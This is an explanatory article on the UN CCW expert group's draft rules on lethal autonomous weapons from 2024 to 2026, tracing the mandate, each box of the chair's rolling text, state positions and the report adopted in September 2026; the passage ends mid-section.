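# The UN draft rules on autonomous weapons: the Geneva chair's rolling text, 2024–2026

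## The convention, the 2023 mandate and the chair's method

The UN draft rules on autonomous weapons are a short text that a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) wrote in Geneva between 2024 and 2026. The group is open to every state that is party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The rules concern lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), roughly defined as weapon systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group and wrote the draft, which diplomats called the "rolling text" because he constantly reissued it. The group adopted a reduced version in September 2026. Two months later, the convention's parties told the group to continue and elaborate an instrument, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

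Much of the wording makes sense only against the treaty it grew up in and the instructions its drafters had.

### A treaty with optional parts

The CCW is a framework of general provisions, and its prohibitions are in protocols annexed to it, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Protocol I, the first of five, bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps, and Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons. Protocol IV, of 1995, bans lasers designed to blind, and Protocol V deals with unexploded and abandoned munitions left after wars. The laser ban is the nearest precedent for autonomous weapons, because states agreed on it before anybody had used the weapon. The parallel was already weakening by spring 2024, when in den Bosch was citing battlefield developments as a reason for urgency.

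Article 8 of the UN *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) sets out how states can add a new protocol. Any High Contracting Party (a state that has joined the convention) may propose one. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties whether they want a conference on the proposal, and must convene one if a majority, of at least eighteen, agrees. Review conferences, which the parties hold about every five years to take stock of the convention, can also consider such proposals. Once adopted, a protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents to it.

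The CCW binds only the states that consent to it. A country joining it must accept at least two of its protocols, and the rest are optional. If one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it are still bound by it in their relations with each other. Participation therefore varies. In July 2023, UNODA counted 126 parties to the convention (the United Nations treaty register now lists 128), 119 to Protocol I and 97 to Protocol V. A sixth protocol, on LAWS, would likewise not bind a military power that did not join it.

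Protocol V is also the most recent of the convention's protocols. The parties adopted it in 2003, and it took effect in November 2006. Press accounts of 30 years without new law under the convention omit this protocol, which reduces the gap to 23 years.

### Consensus

The treaty sets the majority needed to call a conference but gives no voting rule for what the conference adopts. Article 8 requires new protocols to be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention". The rules of procedure do not provide a voting rule either. Rule 34, the rule on decisions in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), refers back to Article 8.

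The real basis for consensus in the CCW is a statement that the president of the Second Review Conference made when the conference adopted its rules. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) records the president's statement, made in connection with Rule 34, that the parties "have proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had never voted. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (2007) shows that the next conference's president repeated the point in 2006. Consensus is thus a settled practice with little written support. The parties could in principle abandon it, but under the same practice one party could block the change. For the expert group, the requirement is unambiguous because the parties have written consensus into its mandates.

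In practice, consensus means that nobody objects, so a single objection can stop a decision. For appointments, the parties often use a "silence procedure", in which a written proposal stands unless someone speaks up against it. The November 2023 meeting that wrote the group's mandate could not confirm its own rules of procedure, because Russia objected to letting observers speak in formal session, while 22 delegations argued for keeping the established practice. Laura Varella and Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, described the dispute in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (2023). They concluded that heavily armed states had turned consensus into a veto, and that the subject belonged in the UN General Assembly.

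The case for staying in the convention rests on which states take part. In den Bosch reminded a conference in Vienna in April 2024 that "the important actors in the field of LAWS" take part in the group (*GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*). The convention's preamble similarly emphasizes the accession of "the militarily significant States". So the dispute is partly about what a rule is worth without those states. A state could simply decline to join a protocol, but a plausible reason to veto it is that an adopted protocol becomes a standard for everyone's conduct, including that of states outside it.

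### Ten years of talks

The parties first took up the subject in 2013, and experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference created the GGE, which held its first session in November 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives an overview of what followed.

The best-known early product is a set of eleven Guiding Principles, which the group completed in 2019 and the parties endorsed that November. Their starting point is that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Among other things, IHL requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions. Under the principles, humans also remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. The last principle,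 added in 2019, is that human-machine interaction should ensure that any use is lawful.

States agreed on the principles but not on what to do about them. The group's 2018 report listed four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of how humans and machines interact and how existing law applies, and no further legal measures. Much the same list appeared in 2019 and in the summary of the next round of talks. In 2021 the group met three times but could not agree on conclusions or recommendations. That December, the Sixth Review Conference gave the group ten more days and asked it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

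Those ten days produced little. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) again listed the rival options, which ranged from binding instruments to no new measures. The sponsors of the working papers were far apart. Eleven states, among them Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, had submitted a complete draft Protocol VI, while Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States had submitted a paper on principles and good practices.

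The 2022 list included one option that cut across this divide, to prohibit and regulate "on the basis of IHL". Diplomats call it the two-tier approach. In the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024), in den Bosch later described it as separating weapons that are inherently incompatible with IHL, which states must prohibit, from weapons that armed forces could use lawfully but which still need regulation. The group's 2023 report already contained elements of both tiers. Under it, states were not to deploy systems that could not comply with international law, and for other systems they should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. By November 2023, the approach's declared supporters included Bulgaria, Denmark, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea and Spain.

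The two-tier approach appeals to advocates of a treaty because it gives them an explicit prohibition, and to sceptics because they can read that prohibition as a restatement of law they already accept. The disagreement then shifts to where the boundary between the tiers lies and whether the second tier creates any new duty.

### The mandate, phrase by phrase

Delegations agreed the new mandate behind closed doors, partly after hours. The United Nations' *Final report* (2023) contains the text. Each of three phrases in its central sentence allowed delegations to postpone a disagreement. The sentence directs the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", then adds "without prejudging its nature" and, finally, "other possible measures".

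The 2023 mandate used the words "formulate, by consensus", although many states wanted the verb "negotiate". Varella and Acheson report that more than 100 states had called for a legally binding instrument by then, and thought that only a mandate to negotiate one would be a meaningful advance. A state can help formulate a text without conceding that treaty negotiations have begun, so the wording left that question for later. Because the mandate required consensus, the majority could not settle it by outvoting the others.

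The 2023 mandate called for "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning components such as a description of the weapons, a prohibition or a duty to test. The group could work on each element separately before agreeing how they would fit together or whether the set was complete. It could also leave the scope for later. At the first session under the mandate, in March 2024, some delegations insisted on a precise definition of LAWS, others were content with a general characterisation, and a third group thought neither was needed.

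The phrase "without prejudging its nature" left open whether the result would be legally binding. The African Group, the Non-Aligned Movement and a group of states for which Costa Rica spoke all wanted a binding treaty. China said it would support one against fully autonomous lethal weapons once there was a common understanding of definitions and "conditions are ripe". Other governments held that existing IHL was sufficient, though some of them saw no use for a new instrument and others thought one could usefully spell out how the existing law applies. All of them could work on the same text because it might end as a protocol, a declaration or a set of guidelines.

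The parties carried the phrase "other possible measures" into the 2023 mandate from those of 2021 and 2022. The phrase accommodated governments that would rather exchange good practice on testing, training or legal reviews of weapons than draft an instrument, and so put off deciding whether the group had to produce an instrument at all. The rest of the sentence also left both courses open, since the group was to take into account the example of the existing protocols and "other options".

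Varella and Acheson called the mandate "heavily caveated" and thought its wording gave an illusion of movement towards negotiations. In den Bosch, in Vienna, called it "more specific and ambitious than previous mandates", and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a training and research foundation, welcomed it as a "concrete step" in a statement to the group (GCSP 2024). The chair has a point about the wording. The word "instrument" does not appear in the operative part of the 2021 or 2022 mandate, and the parties had now asked the group to draft parts of one for the first time, though they made no promise about what would happen to those parts.

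The timetable was equally loose. The group was to meet for ten days a year, finish its work "preferably before the end of 2025" and report to the Seventh Review Conference. The parties later scheduled the conference for 16–20 November 2026, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). A review conference was the natural body to receive the group's work because it can consider new protocols and give the group new instructions.

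In 2023, outside the convention, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* (2025) records that delegates were still invoking the appeal two years later. The appeal did not legally bind the parties. If the group used all its time, the parties would receive the elements of an instrument only about six weeks before the appeal's deadline for a finished treaty.

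### How in den Bosch worked

The 2023 meeting had reserved the chair for the Eastern European Group, one of the regional blocs through which UN members divide up posts, but the post went to in den Bosch. He had 30 days of formal meetings, ten a year split between two sessions, and he held informal consultations around them.

The chair also had more usable time than his predecessor because the new mandate no longer required the group to agree on a report every year, as he pointed out in *GGE LAWS Briefing UN Disarmament Commission*, a speech from spring 2024. In July 2022, the group had begun considering its draft report on the second day of a five-day session and was still considering it on the last.

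Before the first session (4–8 March 2024), the chair sent governments guiding questions on three topics: how to characterise the weapons, how IHL applies to them, and how to reduce risks. He compiled the replies and put summaries on a screen for delegations to discuss. On IHL, he then proposed that the group first reach a common understanding of how existing law applies, then identify practical measures for complying with it, and only "in view of the foregoing" discuss whether new law was needed. He called these steps "boxes", a word later used for the numbered parts of the draft. The sequence put the most divisive question last, after the group had done technical work that both sides could accept.

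Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists three background papers that followed in the spring. The first, of 26 April, gave examples from existing CCW protocols. The second, of 27 May, covered the IHL that already applies to LAWS. The third, of 31 May, covered the measures needed to ensure compliance and possible additional measures. In den Bosch held online consultations with the parties on 7 May, 17 May and 7 June, starting with the characterisation of LAWS and moving on to IHL.

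Observers had a separate meeting on 6 June. The ICRC and two campaign organisations, Stop Killer Robots and Article 36, pointed out that earlier consultations had brought parties and observers together (Varella, *Report of the Informal Consultation with Observers to the CCW*, 2024).

Governments also submitted their own texts. Pakistan submitted elements of an international legal instrument. Ten states, including Australia, Japan, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States, submitted draft articles containing prohibitions and other regulatory measures based on international humanitarian law. Russia and Austria each filed a paper, and seven European states filed one jointly.

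In den Bosch issued a single draft in July 2024, ahead of the August session. He drew on the March discussions, the replies to his questions, the spring consultations and the group's earlier work. The draft covered the characterisation of LAWS, the application of IHL, risk mitigation and accountability. Because delegations were working from one text, a government that objected to a sentence had to propose alternative wording. In a September 2026 speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he said the text had helped delegations move "from political positioning to legal, military and technological consideration".

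The method also gave the chair considerable power, since he chose which proposals went into the first version and how they were worded. He offset this with a condition familiar from other negotiations, that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." A delegation could let any paragraph pass and still object to it until the last day.

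## What the draft said, box by box, from July 2024 to summer 2026

In den Bosch revised the text after each session and sometimes during one. In September 2025 he reissued Box I on two consecutive days, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is the best one to read as a whole because it has all five boxes and delegations went through it box by box in March 2026.

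The text opens with the chair's condition that nothing has reached consensus until everything has, and says that the group "provisionally found consensus" on the wording. On 2 March 2026 the United States told the group that the draft was the chair's proposal and did not reflect provisional consensus, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The American description is more accurate, because the July 2024 version already made the same claim of consensus before the group had discussed it.

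The draft had no legal force, whichever verbs it used. Its verbs indicate how strictly an instrument would bind states if it copied them.

| Wording | Where the December 2025 text uses it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| "prohibited" | Box III, paragraphs 1–3: three kinds of use | A ban |
| "shall" | Box III, paragraph 4: making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring unlawful LAWS | A legal duty in treaty language, here with exceptions |
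| "must" | Box III, paragraph 8; Box V, paragraphs 2, 4 and 5 | A duty |
| "is needed" | Box III, paragraph 6: human judgement and control | A statement of necessity that assigns the duty to nobody |
| "should" | Box III, paragraph 7; all of Box IV; Box V, paragraph 3 | A recommendation |

### Box I: which weapons the text covers

Box I characterises a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with other technology, which "can identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes in those tasks. The draft does not define the three verbs. Roughly, a system identifies a target when it detects and classifies an object, selects it when it picks that object for attack, and engages it when it applies force.

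Because "and" joins the verbs, a weapon has to perform all three tasks to be covered. Earlier versions were broader. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) reproduces the July 2024 text, which covered any weapon system that after activation "can select and engage a target". Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* records the November wording as "identify and/or select, and engage". In den Bosch later removed "identify", then restored it in December 2025 without the "or".

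Canada supported the restored verb "identify", arguing that nobody can meaningfully select an object without first identifying it and that attackers verify that a target is lawful by identifying it. Switzerland feared that the word would exclude most, if not all, of the systems under discussion. Pakistan had explained that a state could get a weapon excluded by loading target data into it beforehand and then arguing that it identifies nothing, even though it chooses and attacks targets on its own.

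Sub-paragraph A, which grew out of an ICRC proposal, was meant to close that gap. Under it, a system still counts as a LAWS if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Israel pointed out that an operator who types GPS coordinates into a missile is also setting parameters. China thought the sub-paragraph might contradict the main definition, because setting parameters could itself be human intervention. It wanted to discuss the sub-paragraph further or delete it. Russia wanted it deleted. Pakistan and Norway saw another gap, since engineers may load target profiles long before any operator is involved.

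India drew the most useful distinction, between settings that fix a particular target, as with a homing missile, and settings that are conditions the weapon checks against whatever it finds. Only the second kind gives a weapon real autonomy. The United States proposed similar wording, which would exclude weapons whose targets the attacking personnel select. India's distinction also answers China's objection, because a person who sets only conditions leaves the choice of the individual target to the machine.

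Sub-paragraph B deals with "lethal". The May 2025 version defined the word as a capacity to cause death. The December version keeps a weapon within the characterisation even if it can be used only to injure people or damage objects. Austria and New Zealand preferred to delete "lethal", which is not a term of IHL. India, China and Russia replied that it is part of the group's mandate. The United States and Israel wanted to add "with lethal force" after "engage a target", and Russia proposed replacing "target" with "manpower". Turkey warned that covering damage to objects could bring in many automated weapons that nobody meant to include.

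ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. A strict reading of "lethal" could therefore exclude many of the autonomous weapons already in service.

Sub-paragraph C leaves the characterisation open to change, including "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which postpones the argument over existing defensive weapons. The ICRC considers that some of these already fit the description, including close-in weapon systems, which shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and active protection systems, which do the same for vehicles. The United States agrees, and stresses that states have used such weapons for decades without legal controversy. China objected to including long-standing conventional weapons. Norway answered that Box I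 restricts nothing by itself, so the later boxes can treat different weapons differently. If the category includes weapons that most navies regard as lawful, as it would under the American position, states cannot reasonably ban all of it and have to argue about particular designs and uses.

The term for the operator also changed, from "human operator" in the July 2024 text to "human user" in the November text and back to "human operator" in the December 2025 text. A weapon is covered if it can act without that person, so the draft includes a ship's gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. Cuba also wanted to include semi-autonomous weapons, in which an operator supervises the selection and engagement of targets. The United States called "human operator" redundant, because it suggests that there are non-human operators, and preferred "personnel operating the system".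 Norway wanted to keep "human", partly because the growing distance between people and decisions to kill is what makes these weapons special, and partly because "operator" might one day mean an AI.

Article 36 had warned that "integrated combination" might imply a single physical unit. Adding "functionally" removed that reading, but Israel and the United States then worried that the text would also cover communication systems or GPS satellites, which support a weapon without being part of it.

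### Box II: the law that already applies

Box II affirms in five short paragraphs that IHL applies fully to the development and use of LAWS, whatever the technology, and imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". The last paragraph repeats the Martens clause, an old provision that protects civilians and combatants through custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation saw merit in including the clause because ethical considerations are relevant to assessing these weapons.

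The main change was the removal from Box II of a link between compliance with the law and human control and judgement. The link was in the November 2024 text, and Article 36 considered it central to the whole draft. In December 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, moved the idea to Box III. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that he did so because Box II is about existing obligations and Box III is about obligations specific to LAWS. The move is tidy, but it makes it easier to argue that human control is a new demand, which states are free to decline.

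Human Rights Watch (2025) complained instead that the draft dealt almost only with IHL, although police forces may also acquire such weapons and human rights law sets stricter limits on police use of force. The CCW's scope helps explain the omission, since it is a treaty about weapons in war.

### Box III: prohibitions and human control

The first three paragraphs prohibit using LAWS that by their nature cannot comply with IHL, using LAWS whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires, and attacking civilians with LAWS. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the opening paragraphs largely repeat existing law. France saw value in that, arguing that states wrote IHL before anyone conceived of autonomous weapons and that spelling out how the law applies would give armed forces legal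 certainty without changing how they fight.

The second prohibition is the best evidence for the French view. According to Article 36, it comes from the draft articles of Australia and its co-sponsors, who include the United States. But the ICRC considers it essential because it turns the general ban on indiscriminate attacks into a test for a particular weapon. A system could fail that test if it keeps learning after activation, so that its user can no longer predict what it will strike.

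Paragraph 4 is weakened by an exception. States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, but may keep, acquire or transfer a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair said he had taken the exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. According to Acheson, observers replied that he had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties, and that the treaty bans a defined set of weapons, whereas the draft's exception would cover weapons that IHL already forbids.

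#### From a ban to "is needed"

The July 2024 text stated that "LAWS that operate without appropriate control or human judgement are prohibited." Digital Watch reports a similar prohibition in the version of 8 November 2024, and Article 36 found that the November draft also included a positive duty to ensure control. In May 2025 the chair proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By December 2025 the draft no longer contained the prohibition. Paragraph 6 instead stated that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that use complies with international law, and paragraph 7 stated that states "should" ensure it.

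The July 2024 wording made a weapon outside human control unlawful for that reason alone. Under the December wording, a critic would also have to show that the weapon broke another rule, for instance because nobody could anticipate its effects. Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition.

The states also had to decide what control consists of. In den Bosch's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* asked whether control had to be direct or could be indirect, and whether taking a device out of its box counted as human intervention ("Probably not"). Human Rights Watch accepted that control need not be absolute, but held that a person should exercise it at the time of the attack. A kill switch is worth little if the operator has no time to press it, and limits set long in advance cannot settle whether the expected civilian harm is excessive at the moment of the strike. The ICRC allows somewhat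 more judgement in advance. Because users do not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, they have to assess every possible strike beforehand, which is feasible only if tight limits keep the number of possible strikes small.

The United States rejected the term "control" and, during the March 2026 session, proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations objected that this was too weak to protect civilians, according to Varella's *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (2026). The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out the American case that IHL already requires human judgement in distinguishing targets, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. On this view, no single threshold suits both a counter-drone system under heavy attack and a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) over a city, and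 fixed standards would hamper forces whose adversaries follow none.

The argument about thresholds is strong against a uniform standard but weaker against this draft, because its phrase begins with "context-appropriate". That leaves the claim that IHL does not mention human control. Pakistan answered that the safeguards should be judged by whether they can meet present-day challenges, regardless of whether older treaties contain the words.

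The Lieber Institute's article also points to a weakness in relying on judgement alone. It reports that Israeli operators in Gaza sometimes spent about twenty seconds on each target that the Lavender system recommended. Lavender is a targeting aid, not a weapon, so the rolling text would not cover it, but the case shows how a human decision can become a formality. The July 2024 text addressed this problem by extending the characterisation to weapons that require "only nominal human input after activation", but the December 2025 version has no such sentence.

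#### Measures A to E

Paragraph 7 lists five ways states should ensure judgement and control. Under A, LAWS operate within a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations. Under B, states should ensure that users can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. C is meant to stop the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. D provides for timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, or both. E confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

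Most of these ideas were already in the July 2024 text, but there they followed the words "States must". Some also became looser. The earlier version barred a system from modifying its mission parameters without appropriate control and human judgement. The added word "significantly" now allows minor changes without them, and the draft does not say who decides what is minor.

The November 2024 text limited targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but has returned to civilian service before the weapon strikes. The ICRC treats the December 2025 wording, "military objects", as the same restriction,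 but the phrase is less exact and could include the bus while soldiers are using it.

No version contained the ban that the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Article 36 wanted most, on autonomous weapons that target people. They argue that the law forbids attacking a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and that a sensor matching shapes or heat to a profile is badly suited to detecting when this protection applies. Human Rights Watch rejected the suggestion that such weapons would be safe away from civilians. It said advocates of cluster munitions had once talked about using them against tanks in a desert, but states then used them repeatedly in cities and towns.

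### Box IV: review, testing, training and bias

Every provision in Box IV is worded as a "should". States should review the legality of new LAWS, and of modifications with a "significant impact" on targeting or effects. They should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations, and train commanders and operators. They should also try to prevent bias in the system, including its data, which may lead it to misclassify some groups of people, and automation bias, the tendency of users to trust a machine's output too readily.

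The recommendation on legal reviews is the oddest, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges that protocol's parties to review new weapons. The draft tries to avoid weakening this duty by saying that states should take the box's measures "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asks for the phrase to be removed because it marks the whole box as not legally binding. Both readings are reasonable, since the phrase protects existing duties for the states that have them but creates no new ones for other states.

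Stop Killer Robots also questioned the testing provision, arguing that simulations can indicate how a simple, deterministic weapon will behave but do not reliably test more complex systems. The objection mattered more because the December text had dropped an earlier requirement that the effects of LAWS be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Without that requirement, a state could test a weapon, fail to understand the results and still have followed the recommendation.

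### Box V: accountability

Under Box V, people and states remain responsible for their decisions on LAWS, since nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. States "must" ensure individual accountability, prevent and suppress violations, and have effective means of investigating incidents. They "should" provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training.

This box met little resistance, partly because both sides want accountability to stay with commanders and operators. The United States has long argued for this, and supporters of a treaty want the same. But Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) notes that people can be meaningfully responsible only for weapons that they meaningfully control. Yet the draft says a state "must" investigate an incident that may have broken the law, but only "should" ensure the human control that might have prevented it.

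### The 42 states and the March 2026 session

On the last day of the September 2025 session, Brazil read out a statement calling the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument". The figure of 42 states associated with the statement refers to two slightly different groups. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) names 39 parties to the convention and three observer states, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand. The written version of 26 November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025), lists 42 parties, plus Kiribati and Thailand as observers. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, and Malawi and Samoa no longer appeared.

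The parties listed in the written version included France, Germany and 15 other NATO members, but not the United Kingdom. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticised the UK's absence because its government calls the CCW its preferred forum. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States were also absent. The statement did not specify a legally binding instrument, which probably made it easier to sign.

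Support for negotiating on the basis of the text grew during the session of 2–6 March 2026. By the end of the week, after a group of African states joined, Varella counted more than 70 states in favour. The chair handed out new versions of Boxes I, II and III on Wednesday night, and delegations argued over the first and third for the next two days. In the United Nations transcript of the closing day, he judged that Box I was approaching a "landing zone", that ideas on human involvement were converging, and that Boxes II and V had broad support. Austria spoke of a breakthrough on one key issue. States had still not reached agreement, and Le Poidevin (2026) reported that week, in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, that Russia and the United States still opposed new binding rules.

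Delegations also discussed how to present the text in the group's final report. Pakistan and Brazil wanted it in an annex, where it would stay in one piece. Pakistan's delegate recalled a 2023 session that ran past one in the morning, when the chair asked delegations what they could live with, and that ended with almost everything deleted. Belgium warned against a "consensus spree" of deletions and suggested drafting the report so that no state had to endorse every word.

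The chair dropped the boxes and, in July 2026, put the elements into paragraphs 25 to 46 of a draft report. The ICRC's August paper shows that the draft again required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and kept detailed measures on human judgement and control, but no longer included the restriction to military objectives by nature. The ICRC urged states to adopt all the elements as a basis for negotiating a treaty, and proposed restoring that restriction and adding a ban on LAWS that target people.

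## The last session and the text adopted in September 2026

The group met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 11 August, In den Bosch had supplemented his July draft report with a paper of suggested changes. On Monday morning he told delegations that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia accepted the rules of procedure on condition that no observer accused a state party of anything, and said the arrangement would lapse if one did.

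Most delegations that spoke were content with the draft. Brazil, speaking for 39 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African Group, called it a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. The group spent much of the week on objections from a smaller number of states.

### Monday to Thursday

Delegations began with paragraph 25, the characterisation of LAWS. Some disliked the phrase "functionally integrated", some wanted the paragraph to mention lethality, and others worried about weapons that lie dormant long after a human has chosen the target. On Monday afternoon, according to a second United Nations transcript, the chair put a compromise on the screen. The new wording described components "that operate together", added the words "lethal force", and referred to the moment of engagement to deal with dormant weapons. Panama objected that IHL does not define lethal force, and that a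 civilian attacked by such a weapon might lose a limb and survive. Australia and South Korea thought the addition harmless, because sub-paragraph (b) would still cover lethal weapons used in a non-lethal way.

By Wednesday the group was discussing legal reviews and testing. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat and welcomed the provisions on predictability, explainability and traceability (United Nations, *6th Meeting*, 2026).

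The chair issued a revised draft on Thursday morning and explained the changes in a session. The largest cut was a paragraph saying that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring unlawful lethal autonomous weapons systems. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but the chair thought "should" would weaken obligations states already have, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. He also reworded the provisions on legal reviews and accountability to allow for differences in states' legal obligations.

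Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the cut. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned that diluting it further would jeopardize the whole package. The United States liked the overall approach but wanted the draft to state the law correctly, which it described as a technical exercise. Russia also asked for more changes. In den Bosch answered "pas trop de zèle" (not too much zeal).

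### The last day

Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, according to two diplomatic sources. Two diplomats said Washington had formally asked at least six countries to back its position on the draft. A senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty. One diplomat nevertheless took the requests as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus. That is plausible, because a government that only wanted to stop the text could have objected on the day without lobbying anyone.

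The group held no formal session on Friday morning, according to UNODA (2026). The afternoon session was short. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch read out his understanding of paragraph 25, Turkey made a long statement, and the chair then proposed to "stop the clock" and reconvene at 7.30 that evening. Under this diplomatic fiction, a meeting officially remains on its last day however late it runs.

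The fiction probably explains why accounts of the adoption differ by a day. The chair dates it to Friday 4 September. An AFP story in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), gives Saturday 5 September, the day the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement.

UNODA lists no webcasts after Friday afternoon, so the recordings do not show which state asked for which of the final cuts. Austria later said that "a few delegations" had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Le Poidevin's sources identified two of these delegations, but the proposals they described came before the evening meeting.

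### Kept, reworded and removed

In den Bosch presented the adopted report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) the following week to the committee preparing the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes his speech and the replies. France said that some elements were missing, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system changing its own mission parameters, technical characteristics of tests, and the practical implementation of accountability. Panama said that ethical considerations and some of the guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice were missing.

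| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | "functionally integrated combination" that "can identify, select, and engage" | Reworded: components "operating together", "capable of" the same three tasks, with loss of life as the result |
| Human who sets target parameters | Does not take a weapon out of the category | Kept, with a new exclusion where personnel determine the specific target or group |
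| Prohibitions on use | Three | Prohibitions kept, according to the chair and France |
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring unlawful LAWS | "shall refrain", with exceptions | Removed on 3 September |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Reworded: control and human judgement, exercised directly or indirectly |
| Ethical considerations | "due regard" | Removed, according to Panama |
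| System changing its own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Removed, according to France |
| Legal review of modified LAWS | Recommended | Removed, according to France |
| Testing | Recommended, including realistic simulations | Technical characteristics missing, according to France |
| Accountability | Duties to prevent, suppress and investigate violations | Responsibility kept; practical implementation missing, according to France |

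The limit on mission parameters was probably removed in the final hours of the session. On Friday afternoon Turkey was still explaining how it read paragraph 36(d), which dealt with functions performed within parameters that a human had authorised. The removal also affects other safeguards, since a restriction on area or duration is less effective if the system may alter it.

Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to keep the restored requirement that LAWS be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On Thursday the chair said that some delegations did not regard such words as agreed terms of IHL, so he added an explanation of them. When he presented the adopted report, he mentioned only a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS "can be understood". The adopted text therefore probably omits the four adjectives, though his summary does not prove it. The difference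 is considerable, because an operator can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects even if the weapon is unreliable.

The new order of "control and human judgement" also matters because "human" now applies only to judgement, whereas in the December phrase it could apply to both nouns. Human Rights Watch had asked the group to link "human" to both. The United Kingdom defended the new order on Monday, arguing that only humans exercise judgement, whereas control consists of measures that states put in place over their systems. On that view, a geographical limit programmed into a weapon counts as control even when nobody is watching the weapon. Italy's account of the adopted text, in which people exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", is consistent with this view.

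### Paragraph 25 and the tank column

The adopted paragraph 25 describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to carry out all three targeting tasks "in a way that results in loss of life" without its human operator intervening.

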